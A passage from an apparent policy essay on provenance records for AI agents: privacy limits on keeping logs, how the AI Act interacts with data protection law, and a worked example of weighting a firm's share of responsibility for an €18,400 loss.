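These measures reduce the exposure but don't remove it. Even a public register that contains only a hash reveals that an interaction took place and when. Rampalli recommends that auditors not keep the provenance they retrieved once they finish a check. That protects the people in the records, but it could make a later appeal or second investigation harder if the firm has deleted its own copy by then.

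Data protection law can override the AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs, so a provider can't assume that the Act allows it to keep every prompt and web page. A firm that uses a recruitment agent might keep the record of each decision longer than the applicants' full documents, so that an auditor could still check who approved a rejection.

Hu and colleagues respond to the objection that detailed records cost too much and favour large companies. They argue that a lack of trust holds back the use of agents more than the cost of records does, citing business surveys about AI agents and research on public trust in self-driving cars. This evidence makes it plausible that trust matters, but it doesn't show that provenance records would increase trust in agents enough to justify the cost of keeping them.

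They also accept that people will disagree about how to weigh different kinds of responsibility, and propose stating the weights openly. Suppose the firm's responsibility is 0.8 for failing to meet standards and 0.2 for poor daily practice. With equal weights, its overall share is 0.5. If daily practice counts three times as much as standards, the share falls to 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.35. For the €18,400 payment, this change in weights would reduce the firm's part of the loss from €9,200 to €6,440, even though the log stayed the same.
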